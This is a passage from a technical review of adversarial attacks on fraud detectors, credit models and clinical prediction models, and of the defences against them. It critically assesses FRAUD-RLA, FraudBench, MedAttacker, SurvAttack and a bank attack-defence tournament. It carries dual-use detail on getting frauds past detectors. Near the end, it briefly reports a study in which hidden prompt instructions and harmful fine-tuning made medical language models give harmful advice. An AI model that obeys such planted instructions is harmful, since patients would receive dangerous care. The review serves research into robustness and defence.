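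In a more unusual test, Cartella and colleagues attacked an unidentified fraud system in production. They planned the attack on a substitute model and submitted 44 altered frauds. The live model gave 35 of them a lower risk score than the originals, and the system accepted six (13.6%) without a human check. With so few attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 27%. The paper also doesn't say how many of the 44 the system would have accepted unaltered. Even so, the test is direct evidence that an attack planned on a substitute can get frauds past a system in real use, and that it works far less often there than on the substitute.

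### Learning from declined payments

Lunghi and colleagues divided a payment's features into controllable, known and unknown, and built the FRAUD-RLA attack around this division. The attack learns only from which payments go through and needs neither the victim's history nor a substitute model.

In each round, the attacker gets a new card and sees its known features, x_k. A small neural network converts these into the mean and covariance of a normal distribution, from which the attacker draws the controllable features, x_c. The attacker submits the payment and gets a reward of 1 if the detector accepts it and 0 if not. Proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that keeps each update small, then makes choices like the accepted ones more likely. Learning the covariance lets the attacker discover combinations of features, such as larger amounts at luxury shops.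 The task is a single-step partially observable Markov decision process, meaning that the attacker makes one choice per payment without seeing the whole situation.

The researchers compared FRAUD-RLA with simple mimicry, which draws the controllable features from a distribution fitted to genuine payments. In *Security evaluation of a banking fraud analysis system*, Carminati, Polino and colleagues (2018) had used a more elaborate form of mimicry to hide frauds from a bank's detector. The table gives the share of frauds that succeeded on simulated card payments. The aggregates cover the histories of both the card and the shop terminal.

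| Detector and attacker's control | FRAUD-RLA, first 300 frauds | First 1,000 | First 4,000 | Best mimicry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, attacker sets everything | 15% | 37% | 75% | 86% |
| Random forest, aggregates unknown | 24% | 25% | 28% | 26% |
| Neural network, attacker sets everything | 72% | 86% | 89% | 90% |
| Neural network, aggregates unknown | 80% | 93% | 97% | 33% |

The random forest and the neural network caught ordinary fraud almost equally well, with recalls of 0.82 and 0.81. Keeping the aggregates out of the attacker's control largely protected the random forest, which missed 28% of frauds over 4,000 attempts, compared with 18% of ordinary frauds. The neural network used the same aggregates but missed nearly all the attacker's frauds. Aggregates that a thief can't control therefore help only if the model relies on them enough, and accuracy on ordinary fraud doesn't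 show whether it does. Lunghi and colleagues are working on training detectors to prioritize such features.

Surprisingly, the neural network did slightly worse when the attacker controlled fewer features. One likely reason is that the test system rejects any payment with a feature among the most extreme 10% of values, so an attack that has to choose more features is more likely to be rejected.

On real card payments, the attack again succeeded more often against the neural network than the random forest. With a quarter of the features fixed and half unknown, it got 96% of 4,000 frauds past the network and 64% past the forest. The features were anonymised, so the researchers chose at random which ones the thief could control. The result therefore shows how well the attack works with missing information in general, but not how well it would work for a real thief.

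Several simplifications help the attacker. The reward is the same for a €1 fraud as for a €1,000 one, so the attack could learn to make payments too small to be worth stealing. The researchers also balanced the data so that frauds were no longer rare, and left out categorical variables, which would include merchant codes. They list categorical variables and limits on payment frequency among the reasons FRAUD-RLA is not an immediate threat to real systems. The attack also uses up cards while it learns. In the first 300 attempts against the random forest with unknown aggregates, the detector stopped about 228 payments, and the thief could have lost a card each time.

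### Does an attack on one detector fool another?

Fok, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Foe for Fraud*, used the same real card dataset, with 492 frauds among 284,807 payments. They attacked a logistic regression with FGSM, shifting every feature by 2.2. Its recall fell from 0.92 to 0.56. Of the 36 altered frauds that fooled it, 34 also fooled a random forest trained on the same data, a transfer rate of 94%.

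A card thief could not make these changes. Apart from the time and the amount, the features are principal components, which are weighted combinations of the original fields, and the attack changed each of the 28 components separately. In the paper's worked example, the amount fell from 19.73 to 17.53, the time shifted by 2.2 seconds, and all the components changed. The experiment does not ensure that a real payment would produce the resulting row.

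The 94% also leaves out every fraud that failed to fool the first model. In the BankSealer study, the researchers ran gradient attacks directly on aggregated rows, assuming that an insider could insert such rows. The basic gradient method fooled the model it was planned on 99.3% of the time, but only 16.1% of its attacks transferred. The much higher rate in Fok and colleagues may come from the size of the shift, since many models may fail to flag a record that has moved far from other frauds. Without a comparison with random shifts of the same size, it is hard to say how much the gradient contributed.

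### Filtering, projection and masks

A tester can deal with impossible records by throwing them away after the attack or by preventing the attack from making them. FraudBench, from Zeng and colleagues, measures how much this choice affects the result. It attacks the same model with the same budget under three protocols:

- Protocol A lets the attack produce any record.
- Protocol B runs the same attack and then filters out the invalid records.
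- Protocol C enforces the rules during the attack. Version C1 repairs the record after each step, which is called projection. Version C2 also applies a mask, a list of ones and zeros that freezes every field the attacker can't change.

In the loan data, a borrower's monthly instalment must equal P·r(1 + r)ᵗ / ((1 + r)ᵗ − 1), where P is the loan amount, r the monthly interest rate and t the number of months. For a loan of 10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months, it is 332.14. If the attack lowers the loan to 9,500 and the instalment to 325, the filter rejects the record, while projection replaces the instalment with the correct 315.54 and lets the attack continue. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025), which tested loan processing among other uses, takes a third approach and penalises broken rules in the attack's objective. Its method can also learn the rules from data.

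The main FraudBench experiment attacked a small neural network with a gradient method called CAPGD. The method took ten steps and could change each standardised number by up to 0.1 standard deviations. The table gives the number of valid flips (changed predictions on records that broke no rules), followed by the PR-AUC after the attack. All figures are averages over three runs.

| Dataset (share of positives) | PR-AUC before attack | Unrestricted | Projection | Projection and mask |
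|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club loans (20%) | 0.308 | 3.7 flips; 0.105 | 2,071.0 flips; 0.105 | 2,832.3 flips; 0.105 |
| IEEE-CIS online payments (3.5%) | 0.433 | 0.0 flips; 0.075 | 93.7 flips; 0.079 | 4.3 flips; 0.412 |
| Sparkov simulated card payments (0.6%) | 0.626 | 0.0 flips; 0.005 | 17.0 flips; 0.440 | 13.0 flips; 0.501 |

Filtering leaves only the valid flips in the "unrestricted" column. A lender that tested its model this way would find about four successful attacks on the loan data, while an attacker who followed the rules from the start would have 2,832. A low count after filtering may only mean that the attack produced few valid records.

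The PR-AUC after filtering is also misleading. It returns almost exactly to its value before the attack (0.306 on the loan data, compared with 0.308 before), so it mostly measures ordinary accuracy. This probably explains why the protocol changed which model looked best on IEEE-CIS. Under an unrestricted black-box attack, the neural network had a PR-AUC of 0.109 and XGBoost had 0.037. After filtering, XGBoost scored 0.548 and the neural network 0.432.

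### Why the mask helps one attacker and stops another

On the loan data, a mask that froze the fields applicants can't influence raised the number of valid flips from 2,071 to 2,832. The total number of flips, calculated by dividing the valid flips by the share of flips that were valid, was about 2,830 both with and without the mask. The attack could therefore flip just as many predictions by changing only the fields applicants can influence. Valid flips increased because the mask prevented changes that made records invalid, such as giving a borrower more open credit accounts than accounts in total.

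On IEEE-CIS, adding the mask, which freezes fields that an online buyer can't change, reduced the total number of flips from about 198 to 4.3. The model relied mostly on these fields, so the attack had little effect without changing them. A test therefore has to enforce two separate requirements: the altered values must be valid, and the attacker must be able to change those fields.

Projection can also prevent an attack from changing categorical fields. A card type enters the model as a group of numbers, with 1 for the actual type and 0 for the others. The attack can lower the 1 to 0.9 and raise a 0 to 0.1, but projection then keeps the largest number, which is still the original type. If the benchmark leaves these entries unscaled, as its description suggests, a budget of 0.1 can never change a category. On Sparkov, projection alone raised the PR-AUC from 0.005 to 0.440, so most of the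 unrestricted attack's success probably came from impossible mixtures of categories. FraudBench therefore provides little evidence about how detectors respond when a thief chooses a different kind of merchant, the change most relevant to transaction sequences.

### A ranking worse than random

On the loan data, the attack in effect reversed the model's ranking. The PR-AUC after the attack was 0.105, compared with 0.20 for a random ranking. With 20% defaulters, the lowest possible value is about 0.107, which a model reaches by ranking every defaulter as safer than every reliable borrower. The small discrepancy may come from how the program calculates the area.

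Altering only the defaulters' records could in principle do this, but the attack would have to make every defaulter look safer than the safest reliable borrower with small changes to a few fields. This is much easier if the attack also makes reliable borrowers look risky. Zeng and colleagues define the attack for any test record and its label, without restricting it to defaulters, which suggests that they altered the reliable borrowers' records too. Only their published code could confirm this.

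A dishonest applicant can't edit other people's applications and would have little reason to make them look worse. If the attack did alter both groups, 0.105 greatly exaggerates what dishonest applicants could do to the ranking. The 2,832 flips, about 11% of the roughly 26,800 test records, might also include reliable borrowers whom the model now refuses. A lender needs to know what share of refused defaulters the attack gets accepted, but FraudBench doesn't report it.

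### Defences and weak comparisons

Adversarial training was the best defence for the neural network on the three datasets in the table. Under projection and the mask, it raised the PR-AUC from 0.105 to 0.316 on the loan data, from 0.412 to 0.453 on IEEE-CIS, and from 0.501 to 0.577 on Sparkov. The first two results are slightly higher than the undefended network's PR-AUC with no attack. The extra training may have made the network better in general, or it may have made the network's weaknesses harder for CAPGD to find. Testing a different kind of attack could help distinguish these explanations.

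The other simple defence clipped any number more than three standard deviations from its mean. It left the loan result at 0.105 and made the other two worse, at 0.367 and 0.326. An attack that moves each number by a tenth of a standard deviation rarely brings one near the clipping limit, so clipping could undo little of it. Clipping may also have removed useful information, since an extreme amount can be a sign of fraud.

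FraudBench has no valid gradient attack on tree models because a decision tree's output changes in jumps, leaving no useful gradient. Its findings for XGBoost depend on black-box attacks, which gave very different results. On the real card dataset, XGBoost kept a PR-AUC of 0.774 under Square Attack, which makes random changes and keeps those that help, but fell to 0.002 under HopSkipJump. The two attacks may not have had equally strict budgets, but the difference is too large for the Square Attack result to count as evidence that the trees are robust.

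Some of the results are even less reliable because the samples are small. The benchmark uses a tenth of each dataset and tests on a fifth of that, so the test set from the real card dataset contains only about ten frauds. Across only three runs on that dataset, the neural network's PR-AUC before any attack was 0.683 ± 0.189.

FraudBench also treats each payment as a separate row in a table. A thief's first payment changes the aggregates for the second, but the benchmark does not update them. The BankSealer experiment recalculated them, so it is a better model for testing a detector on a real sequence, even though its frauds were artificial.

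### Budgets in money

Limiting changes to a tenth of a standard deviation per field is convenient for comparing models, but it doesn't reflect what an attack costs. Typing a higher income on an application costs nothing unless the lender asks for proof, while a year of regular savings takes money. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend budgets based on money, profit and the attacker's costs. Breckenridge and colleagues used such a budget in their purchase experiment, but their target was not a fraud detector.

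If a thief pays c for a stolen card, a payment succeeds with probability s, and a success brings in v, the expected profit per card is s·v − c. Suppose a card costs €20. Against the random forest with unknown aggregates, where 28% of payments succeed, the thief profits on average only if each successful payment brings in more than about €71. Against the neural network, where 97% succeed, about €21 is enough. A bank could therefore make small frauds unprofitable without stopping all of them.

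These break-even amounts assume that the success rate stays the same for larger payments. FRAUD-RLA doesn't test this assumption because it rewards every accepted payment equally. Rewarding the amount stolen minus the price of the card would measure profit instead. The attacker would then have to choose between large payments that the bank often stops and small ones that barely pay for the card.

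## Attacks on models that read diagnosis codes and measurements

Hospital records contain measurements, diagnosis codes and free text, and an attacker has to alter each differently. Measurements can change by small amounts, such as a sodium level going from 140 to 141, so gradient methods from image research work fairly well on them. An attacker can only change a diagnosis code by replacing it with another code. In a doctor's note, a misspelling that a colleague would hardly notice can produce a word that isn't in the model's vocabulary.

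### Measurements

The main study of measurements, *Identify Susceptible Locations in Medical Records via Adversarial Attacks* (Sun, Tang and colleagues, 2018), used an attack to find the entries that matter most if staff measure or record them wrongly, rather than to study attackers. The target was an LSTM that predicts death in hospital from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care patients in Boston. Each of the 37,559 records is a grid of 19 measurements (six vital signs and 13 laboratory tests) over 48 hours, with every value rescaled to between 0 and 1. The model had a ROC AUC of 0.91.

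For a record X, the attack looks for an altered record X̃ that minimises

max{Z_y(X̃) − Z_ỹ(X̃), −κ} + λ‖X̃ − X‖₁.

Z_y is the model's logit for its original prediction, such as survival, and Z_ỹ is its logit for the opposite one. The first term is the margin between them. With κ = 0, the usual setting, lowering the margin below zero has no further benefit, because the prediction has already changed. The second term is λ times the sum of the absolute changes to all the entries (their L1 norm).

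Penalizing the absolute value of each change keeps the number of changes low. If the penalty squared each change, four changes of 0.1 would add 0.04 and a single change of 0.4 would add 0.16, so the attack would favor many small changes. With absolute values, both add 0.4, and the attack does best by concentrating on the entries that affect the prediction most. Sun and colleagues wanted to change few entries because altering many at once could give a record the pattern of a disease the patient never had. A short list of entries is also more useful to a nurse who has to check them.

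For more than half of the patients whom the model had correctly predicted would survive, changing about 3% of the entries (about 27 of 912) by at most 0.15 each was enough to make it predict death. Making it predict survival for a dying patient was harder.

A change of 0.15 is small compared with the full range of a measurement, but larger than a rounding error. Sun and colleagues had removed outliers, so the remaining values span at most four times the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles. If the middle half of sodium values spanned 6 units, a change of 0.15 could be as large as 3.6 units.

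The changes also don't correspond to individual measurement errors. Staff don't run every blood test every hour, so Sun and colleagues filled gaps in a record with the patient's average for the missing test. The attack could therefore alter a potassium value for an hour when nobody had drawn blood. A real laboratory error would alter one measured value and, through the average, slightly shift all the filled-in values for that test.

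### Which measurements are susceptible

Sun and colleagues ranked the measurements by a susceptibility score. For each measurement at each hour, they multiplied the largest change the attack made in any patient by the share of patients in whom it changed that entry, then added up the results over the 48 hours. Sodium (0.64) and carbon dioxide in arterial blood (0.61) scored highest when the attack turned predicted survival into predicted death. When it turned predicted death into predicted survival, creatinine, a marker of kidney function, scored highest (1.95), followed by sodium (1.48). Body temperature was near the bottom in both cases.

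The score may be a poor guide to which measurements staff should double-check. Suppose the attack changes two measurements in 10% of patients each, one by up to 0.4 and the other by up to 0.05. The first scores 0.04 and the second 0.005, even though a much smaller error in the second helped reverse a prediction. The score also doesn't account for how often each kind of error happens in practice. A hospital would learn more by limiting each change to the test's known error and counting how many predictions still changed.

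Individual records can still reveal faults in the model. For one patient, the attack changed the model's prediction from survival to death partly by lowering creatinine. Low creatinine usually means the kidneys are working well, so few doctors would worry more after seeing it fall, although in a frail patient it can reflect lost muscle.

Most of the changes were in the latest hours. This may be because recurrent networks give recent events more weight, or because the last hours before a prediction are the most clinically informative. Padding may also have contributed. Half of the records covered 32 hours or less, and the researchers padded these at the start to reach 48, so the early part of the grid often held no data to change.

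*Susceptible Temporal Patterns Discovery* (2021) uses attacks on MIMIC-III records to find patterns over time that might help doctors decide what to monitor. *Sex-Stratified Machine Learning for the Prediction of Post-COVID Condition* (2026) applies FGSM and a stronger gradient attack to models that predict lasting illness after COVID-19, to simulate laboratory noise. But these attacks push every input in the direction that harms the prediction most, which laboratory errors would not be expected to do. Random errors of a realistic size would be a better test of how noise affects the models.

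### Changing diagnosis codes

*Longitudinal Adversarial Attack on Electronic Health Records Data* (An, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) introduced LAVA, an early attack on diagnosis codes. LAVA chooses changes by combining an attention mechanism with a saliency map, which estimates how much each code affects the output. It tries to keep the changes few and hard to detect. It cut the PR-AUC of attention-based models from 0.5 to 0.08.

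A fall like that can happen even when most predictions stay the same. Suppose a model ranks all 100 sick patients above all 900 healthy ones, and an attack moves 99 of the healthy patients to the top. The PR-AUC drops from 1 to 0.31, although the attack altered only about a tenth of the records. In a separate test against Retain, a recurrent network with attention, LAVA reversed between 11% and 12% of predictions.

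That test comes from Ye and colleagues, whose own attack, MedAttacker, needs only the model's scores. MedAttacker first works out where in the record to make a change. To measure the contribution of visit t, it scores the record up to that visit and subtracts the score up to the visit before:

ξ_t = F([v₁, …, v_t]) − F([v₁, …, v_{t−1}]).

Suppose a heart-failure model gives the invented patient from the start of this report a score of 0.10 with no visits, 0.20 after the first, 0.35 after the second and 0.80 after the third. The visits contribute 0.10, 0.15 and 0.45, so MedAttacker starts with a 64% chance of choosing the third visit.

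Within that visit, the attack removes one code at a time and records how far the score falls. If the score falls by 0.30 without the code for kidney disease (585.3), by 0.08 without the one for diabetes and by 0.02 without the one for high blood pressure, the attack starts with a 75% chance of choosing the kidney code. It then tries up to ten other codes from the same category and keeps the one that moves the score furthest in the intended direction. The size of that change is the reward for a reinforcement-learning algorithm, which over many attempts becomes more likely to choose the visits and codes that earned large rewards.

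Ye and colleagues tested MedAttacker on three sets of insurance claims, with 1,431 to 1,848 test patients each. The targets were Retain, the transformer SAnD, and HiTANet, which makes more use of the time between visits. The attack could change five codes. The table gives the share of all test patients for whom the attack turned a correct prediction into a wrong one, followed by the same share for five random changes.

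| Disease | HiTANet | Retain | SAnD | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 23.1% (1.6%) | 9.0% (1.0%) | 3.5% (0.4%) | 11.8% (1.0%) |
| Kidney disease | 21.9% (1.2%) | 8.8% (0.6%) | 12.9% (1.9%) | 14.6% (1.2%) |
| Dementia | 26.8% (1.7%) | 14.7% (1.3%) | 4.4% (0.7%) | 15.3% (1.2%) |

These models withstood attack much better than the heart-disease LSTM in the 2020 attackability paper, where one change per patient was enough for the attack to succeed. However, the two studies used different patients, networks and attack rules. The earlier search could add any code to any visit, whereas MedAttacker had to stay within a category.

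Attacks succeeded more often when the attacker could make more changes or edit more visits. For heart failure and HiTANet, raising the limit from five changes to 15 increased the success rate from 23.1% to 30.5%. Keeping the limit at five but doubling the number of visits the attacker could edit, from 20 to 40, increased it to 31.3%. Locking old visits against editing might therefore protect a hospital as much as catching most of the individual changes.

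Reinforcement learning added little to MedAttacker's success rate. PWWS, an attack from text research that ranks the codes by score without learning, averaged success rates of 10.5%, 14.3% and 14.9% on the three diseases. On kidney disease, MedAttacker's advantage over PWWS was fewer than four patients out of 1,686. Choosing the most damaging substitute mattered more. Without that step, MedAttacker's success rate against HiTANet on heart failure fell from 23.1% to 18.0%.

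The results also do not establish an upper limit on the success rate of an attacker who knows the model's parameters. On dementia, LAVA reversed only 11.4% of Retain's predictions with access to the gradients, while MedAttacker reversed 14.7% without them. An attacker with that access could run both, so LAVA's rate is not the maximum.

Ye and colleagues recommend transformers as a defence because SAnD, a transformer, lost less than five percentage points of accuracy under attack on heart failure and dementia. But it lost more than Retain did on kidney disease. Uneven results from one transformer are too little evidence for choosing an architecture.

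### Same category, different prognosis

Changing a patient's record does not change whether the patient will develop heart failure, so researchers can keep the original outcome as the correct answer. But the best estimate from the altered record may be different, even if codes are replaced only with others from the same category. For example, stage 1 and stage 5 kidney disease (codes 585.1 and 585.5) belong to the same category but have very different prognoses.

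In Ye and colleagues' worked example, three substitutions cut a patient's heart-failure score from 0.70 to 0.33. The attack replaced low back pain with a neck disorder, chronic airway obstruction with another form of chronic bronchitis, and alcohol abuse with alcohol dependence in remission. A doctor would not halve the estimate because a patient's pain was in the neck rather than the back, and the change of lung diagnosis is also slight. The change to the alcohol code is bigger, and it makes the history odd because the next two visits still list alcohol abuse. The example looks like a fault in the model, but the paper doesn't report the separate effect of each substitution or any review of the altered records by doctors.

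Nayebi Kerdabadi, Hadizadeh Moghaddam and colleagues (2024), in *SurvAttack*, show that neighbouring codes can exclude each other. Type 1 and type 2 diabetes (250.01 and 250.00) are siblings in ICD-9, but patients almost never have both. The same is true of open and closed fractures of the neck of the femur. SurvAttack therefore accepts a sibling code only if it often occurs with the original code. It also uses a neural network to summarise each record as a vector, and requires the altered record's vector to stay close to that of the original record.

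Serious diagnoses can pass these checks. SurvAttack can add, remove or replace codes, and the diagnosis it added most often, in 12.4% of attacks, was a heart attack. The models it targeted predict how soon a patient will suffer acute kidney injury, and the paper cites research that a heart attack makes this injury 2.6 times as likely. A model would therefore be correct to raise its estimate after such an addition. The average patient had about 66 codes, so adding one may have barely changed the vector that summarises the record, however serious the diagnosis.

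In tests by Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues, SurvAttack lowered the C-index of four models from between 0.62 and 0.71 to between 0.06 and 0.08. The C-index is the share of comparable pairs of patients that a model ranks in the right order, so the models ranked nearly every pair wrongly, while guessing would have scored 0.5. The attack altered the records of all 3,549 test patients and used their true outcomes to decide whether to raise or lower each prediction. It raised the predicted risk for patients who had no recorded kidney injury and lowered it for those who did. To do the same in a hospital, an attacker would have to predict these outcomes more accurately than the model does.

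The study's random baseline isn't a reliable comparison either. It lowered the C-index of the DeepHit model to 0.33. Edits chosen without using patients' outcomes should push the C-index toward 0.5, not far below it, so the baseline probably also used the outcomes.

### Who could run the search

Ye and colleagues don't report how many scores MedAttacker needs for each patient, but the number can be estimated from the method. For a record of 20 visits with about 85 codes, it needs roughly 105 scores to find the sensitive places and up to 50 more to choose five substitutes. The paper also lists a setting of 500 without explaining it. If this is the number of learning attempts, the total rises to about 25,000.

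A doctor who opens a patient's chart sees one score for the current record. To get another, the doctor would have to change the chart and wait for the system to recalculate, and the record system would normally log the change. Customers of an online prediction service could submit thousands of invented records, as Ye and colleagues assume, but the operator could notice or limit such traffic. An engineer at the supplier could score any number of records, but would probably also have the model file and so would not need a black-box attack.

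Models that work by simulation would make the search slower. At Epic's 60 simulated futures per score, 25,000 scores would take 1.5 million simulations.

As with bank models, an attacker could plan the changes on a substitute model instead of querying the target, but MedAttacker and SurvAttack were not tested this way. Ye and colleagues offer MedAttacker's average success rate over their three targets as an estimate for an unknown model. However, MedAttacker could query each target directly, so the average describes an attacker who doesn't know the type of network but can still get scores from it. It doesn't estimate how well an attack would work if planned without those scores.

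### Misspelled notes

In many hospitals a person, or increasingly a program, reads the discharge summary and assigns diagnosis codes. Raja and Tuwani (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems for ICD-9 Code Assignment*, attacked a convolutional network that assigns the 50 most common codes to MIMIC-III summaries. The attack uses the gradient to find an influential word, then tries every typo it can make by inserting, deleting or swapping letters, or replacing a letter with one from a neighbouring key. It keeps the most damaging typo and moves on to another word.

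Raja and Tuwani measured the share of the network's top five codes that were correct. It began at 0.62.

| Misspelled words | Words chosen by gradient | Words chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.549 | 0.592 |
| 20 | 0.462 | 0.574 |
| 30 | 0.377 | 0.567 |

The average summary has about 1,400 words, so even 30 typos affect only about 2% of them. The network's vocabulary includes only words that occurred at least three times in training, and it treats all others as the same unknown word. A human reader would easily recognize "hypertnesion" as hypertension, but the network gets almost no information from the misspelled word. Because a competent reader would not change their mind over such typos, this is a much clearer fault than most of the code substitutions.

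The random column is meant to represent ordinary typing errors, but it probably overstates their harm, because the attack appears to have picked the most damaging typo for each randomly chosen word. On the other hand, doctors in a hurry may make more than 30 errors or use abbreviations that were not in the network's training data.

An attacker would need the network's parameters and the chance to edit a summary before it is coded. Someone with that access might find it easier to change the diagnosis in plain words, but typos look like accidents.

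### Errors without an attacker

The random changes in Ye and colleagues' experiment give a rough idea of how scattered coding errors affect predictions. Five random substitutions reversed a correct prediction for fewer than 2% of patients, whichever model and disease they tested. Such errors are therefore fairly unlikely to reverse a correct prediction for any one patient, at least compared with a deliberate attack.

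Across a whole hospital, random errors may still do more damage than an attacker. If 100,000 patients each had five such errors in their records, the average rate for heart failure would give about 990 newly wrong predictions. An attacker with MedAttacker's average success rate would have to alter the records of about 8,400 patients to cause as many. The figure of five errors per patient is invented, and real errors also include omitted codes and diagnoses from the wrong category. The count also leaves out errors that would happen to correct a wrong prediction.

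Raja and Tuwani attribute coding errors to inexperienced coders, differences between coders, wrongly grouped codes and mistakes in discharge summaries. They cite an estimate that preventable errors cost Medicare, the US public insurer, $31.6 billion in fiscal year 2018. The estimate doesn't measure what share of codes are wrong or how many of the errors would affect a clinical prediction.

Errors can also follow a pattern that random substitutions cannot reproduce. Suppose a clinic installs new software that records every case of high blood pressure as 401.1 instead of 401.9, and the risk model gives the two codes different weights. All the affected scores then move in the same direction. The model may still rank the clinic's patients in nearly the right order, so its ROC AUC hardly changes, even though many patients cross the alert threshold.

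Moving a model to another hospital changes the codes on a larger scale. *Scaling Electronic Health Record Foundation Models for Population Health Management* (2025) describes a model that was moved to a different health system, where more than 20% of the medical codes did not match. After the researchers matched the codes, the model performed well with a handful of local examples. This suggests that much of the damage from unfamiliar codes can be repaired if someone notices the mismatch before the model goes into use.

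The damage done by a change of coding alone is harder to estimate. *Tokenization Tradeoffs in Structured EHR Foundation Models* (2026) recommends making it a priority to match vocabularies between hospitals. But its main models were trained on data from a single children's hospital, and the tests elsewhere could not separate the effect of unfamiliar codes from that of differences in patients and institutions. Re-coding the same patients' records to follow two hospitals' practices and comparing the scores would isolate the effect of coding.

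Part of the problem is that most transformer models of medical records treat diagnosis codes as unrelated symbols, so nothing in their design links 401.9 and 401.1, which are both codes for high blood pressure. *Hierarchical Modeling of ICD Codes in EHR Foundation Models* (2026) finds that adding the ICD hierarchy consistently improves predictions and can also help when the data change. Representing the hierarchy as a graph transferred better to other datasets than adding it as extra tokens. Adding the hierarchy might also weaken attacks like MedAttacker, because if related codes share part of their representation, replacing one with another changes the model's input less. Confirming this would require attacking such a model.

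*A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare* lists altered inputs, wrong labels, changes of population and adversarial attacks as separate problems. A hospital often can't tell from the record which problem it has, since a wrong code looks the same whether a clerk or an intruder entered it. Attacks differ from accidents in which errors occur and how often, because an attacker searches for combinations that a clerk would almost never enter by mistake.

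### Newer models

SurvAttack, from December 2024, appears to be the most recent published attack on sequences of diagnosis and drug codes. Nobody seems to have repeated the attacks of Sun, An or Ye on the large health record models of 2025 and 2026, such as Epic's, so the figures for those attacks still describe small networks. Ye and colleagues also used ICD-9 diagnosis codes, which American hospitals stopped using for billing in 2015.

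Recent work has moved toward language models that read structured records, and mostly tests them on changes that could occur in normal use. *Toward Better EHR Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) changes the order in which a model receives a patient's measurements when it predicts death. It also trains the model on one hospital's data and tests it on another's.

*EHR-RobustGym* (Qiao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested language models that answer questions by searching a hospital database of 365,000 patients. For each question with an answer in the records, the paper included a similar one with a condition that the records didn't support. One of these questions asked for the first dose of insulin after a patient's potassium rose above 6.0. The patient had received insulin at 09:00, but the high potassium result came at 10:00 and no dose followed, so the correct response was that there was none. One model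 reported the 09:00 dose.

On average, seven commercial and large open models succeeded on 62.2% of the answerable questions and 37.9% of the unanswerable ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best on both, scored 83.4% and 58.4%. Qiao and colleagues changed the questions but not the database, so these figures don't measure how the models would respond to altered codes. They do show that a model can read an accurate record and still assert something it doesn't contain. After training on such pairs, Qwen3-14B, a much smaller model, rose from 12.1% to 70.4% on the answerable questions and from 5.9% to 62.6% on the unanswerable ones.

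Researchers who attack medical language models have often left the patient's record unchanged. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (2025) used 1,200 patient notes from MIMIC-III to test whether an attacker could make GPT-4 and related models discourage COVID-19 vaccination, prescribe more ibuprofen or order unnecessary scans. The attacker either added hidden instructions to the prompt or retrained the model on harmful examples. A hospital's software supplier could do this without changing any diagnosis codes, so checking the records would not reveal the attack.

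## Defences tested against attacks on transaction histories

A bank that designs both the attack and the defence can easily overrate the defence, because it knows which attack to expect. Zaytsev and colleagues avoided this by running a competition in which separate teams attacked and defended a credit-default model.

### The tournament

The organisers trained a GRU on 300 transactions from each of 50,000 customers of a bank. Attackers could change up to ten of a customer's transactions, within the limits on amounts described earlier.

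In the first phase, 58 participants attacked the GRU with full access to it, and 42 tried to build a more robust replacement. An attack's score was the fall in ROC AUC it caused. A defence's score was the harmonic mean of its ROC AUC on clean and on attacked histories, which penalises a model that does well on only one. A model with 0.75 on clean histories and 0.55 on attacked ones scores 0.63, while one with 0.65 on both scores 0.65.

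The ten best participants from each track then competed in a tournament, each with two entries. The attackers submitted altered histories without seeing or querying the defended models.

Attackers with access to the model cut its ROC AUC from about 0.70 to about 0.25 in around two weeks. In the tournament, ROC AUC fell by only about 0.05 on average, or about five more misranked pairs of customers in every hundred. Some pairings of attack and defence produced almost no drop.

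A ROC AUC of 0.25 is well below the 0.5 expected from guessing, and attackers can reach it only by changing how the model ranks customers, including reliable ones. The organisers' baseline attack did this by adding the last ten transactions of a typical defaulter to reliable customers' histories, and doing the reverse for defaulters. The other attackers didn't have the labels of the customers they altered, but they could have come close to this score without them by reversing a model's ranking. Reversing the GRU's ranking would turn its ROC AUC of 0.70 into 0.30, and reversing the ranking of a slightly better model, with a ROC AUC of 0.74, would give 0.26.

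The figure therefore assumes that every customer attacks the model and that many of the safest ones try to look like defaulters, whereas real applicants all want to look safer. If only 1% of future defaulters attacked, and each moved to the bottom of the risk ranking, the ROC AUC would fall from 0.70 to about 0.69. The bank would barely notice the drop, although each of those applicants might have obtained a loan.

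### Six models under seven attacks

After the competition, Zaytsev and colleagues compared six models, most of them based on leading entries, under seven planned attacks. Five of the attacks use a greedy search that takes ten steps, tries 1,000 substitutions at each step and keeps the most damaging one. The other two use gradients. The attacks differ mainly in which model is used to plan them. The table gives the ROC AUC of each defended model under some of these attacks.

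| Model | No attack | Ten random changes | Search planned on the plain GRU | Search planned on the single boosted model | Mean of the seven planned attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GRU | 0.7035 | 0.7007 | 0.3958 | 0.6924 | 0.5548 |
| GRU averaged over subsamples | 0.7134 | 0.7192 | 0.7048 | 0.7105 | 0.7082 |
| Single boosted model | 0.7415 | 0.7269 | 0.7188 | 0.3783 | 0.5983 |
| Two boosted models | 0.7432 | 0.7383 | 0.7408 | 0.4250 | 0.6426 |
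| Five boosted models, three on untouchable features | 0.7519 | 0.7457 | 0.7473 | 0.5347 | 0.6825 |
| Boosted models with a filter | 0.7529 | 0.7461 | 0.7556 | 0.7157 | 0.7406 |

At the dataset's default rate of 4%, a test group of 4,000 customers contains about 160 defaulters, so a ROC AUC near 0.74 has a standard error of roughly 0.02. Comparisons between models on the same customers are more precise, but differences of 0.01 in the table could still be due to chance.

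### Averaging over subsamples

The simplest defence keeps the original GRU and averages its scores on nine random samples, each containing 90% of the customer's transactions. This takes nine times as much computing, but it raised the ROC AUC on clean histories by about 0.01.

The defence works surprisingly well, given that a random 90% sample keeps, on average, nine of the ten altered transactions. Removing them therefore can't explain its success, and the order of the transactions is a more likely explanation. Zaytsev and colleagues describe the method as sampling in one place and as averaging over permutations in another, and they conclude that the model can safely ignore the order. If the subsamples are shuffled, an attack can no longer benefit from placing certain codes at certain positions, such as the end of the history. This would fit the suspicion that recurrent networks give recent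 events too much weight, but nobody has separated the effects of shuffling and sampling.

The defence held up less well on a second dataset, where the task is to predict which customers will leave the bank. Histories there average 100 transactions. When the attacker used the plain network to plan three changes to a history, about the same proportion as ten in 300, the averaged network's score fell from 0.764 to 0.667.

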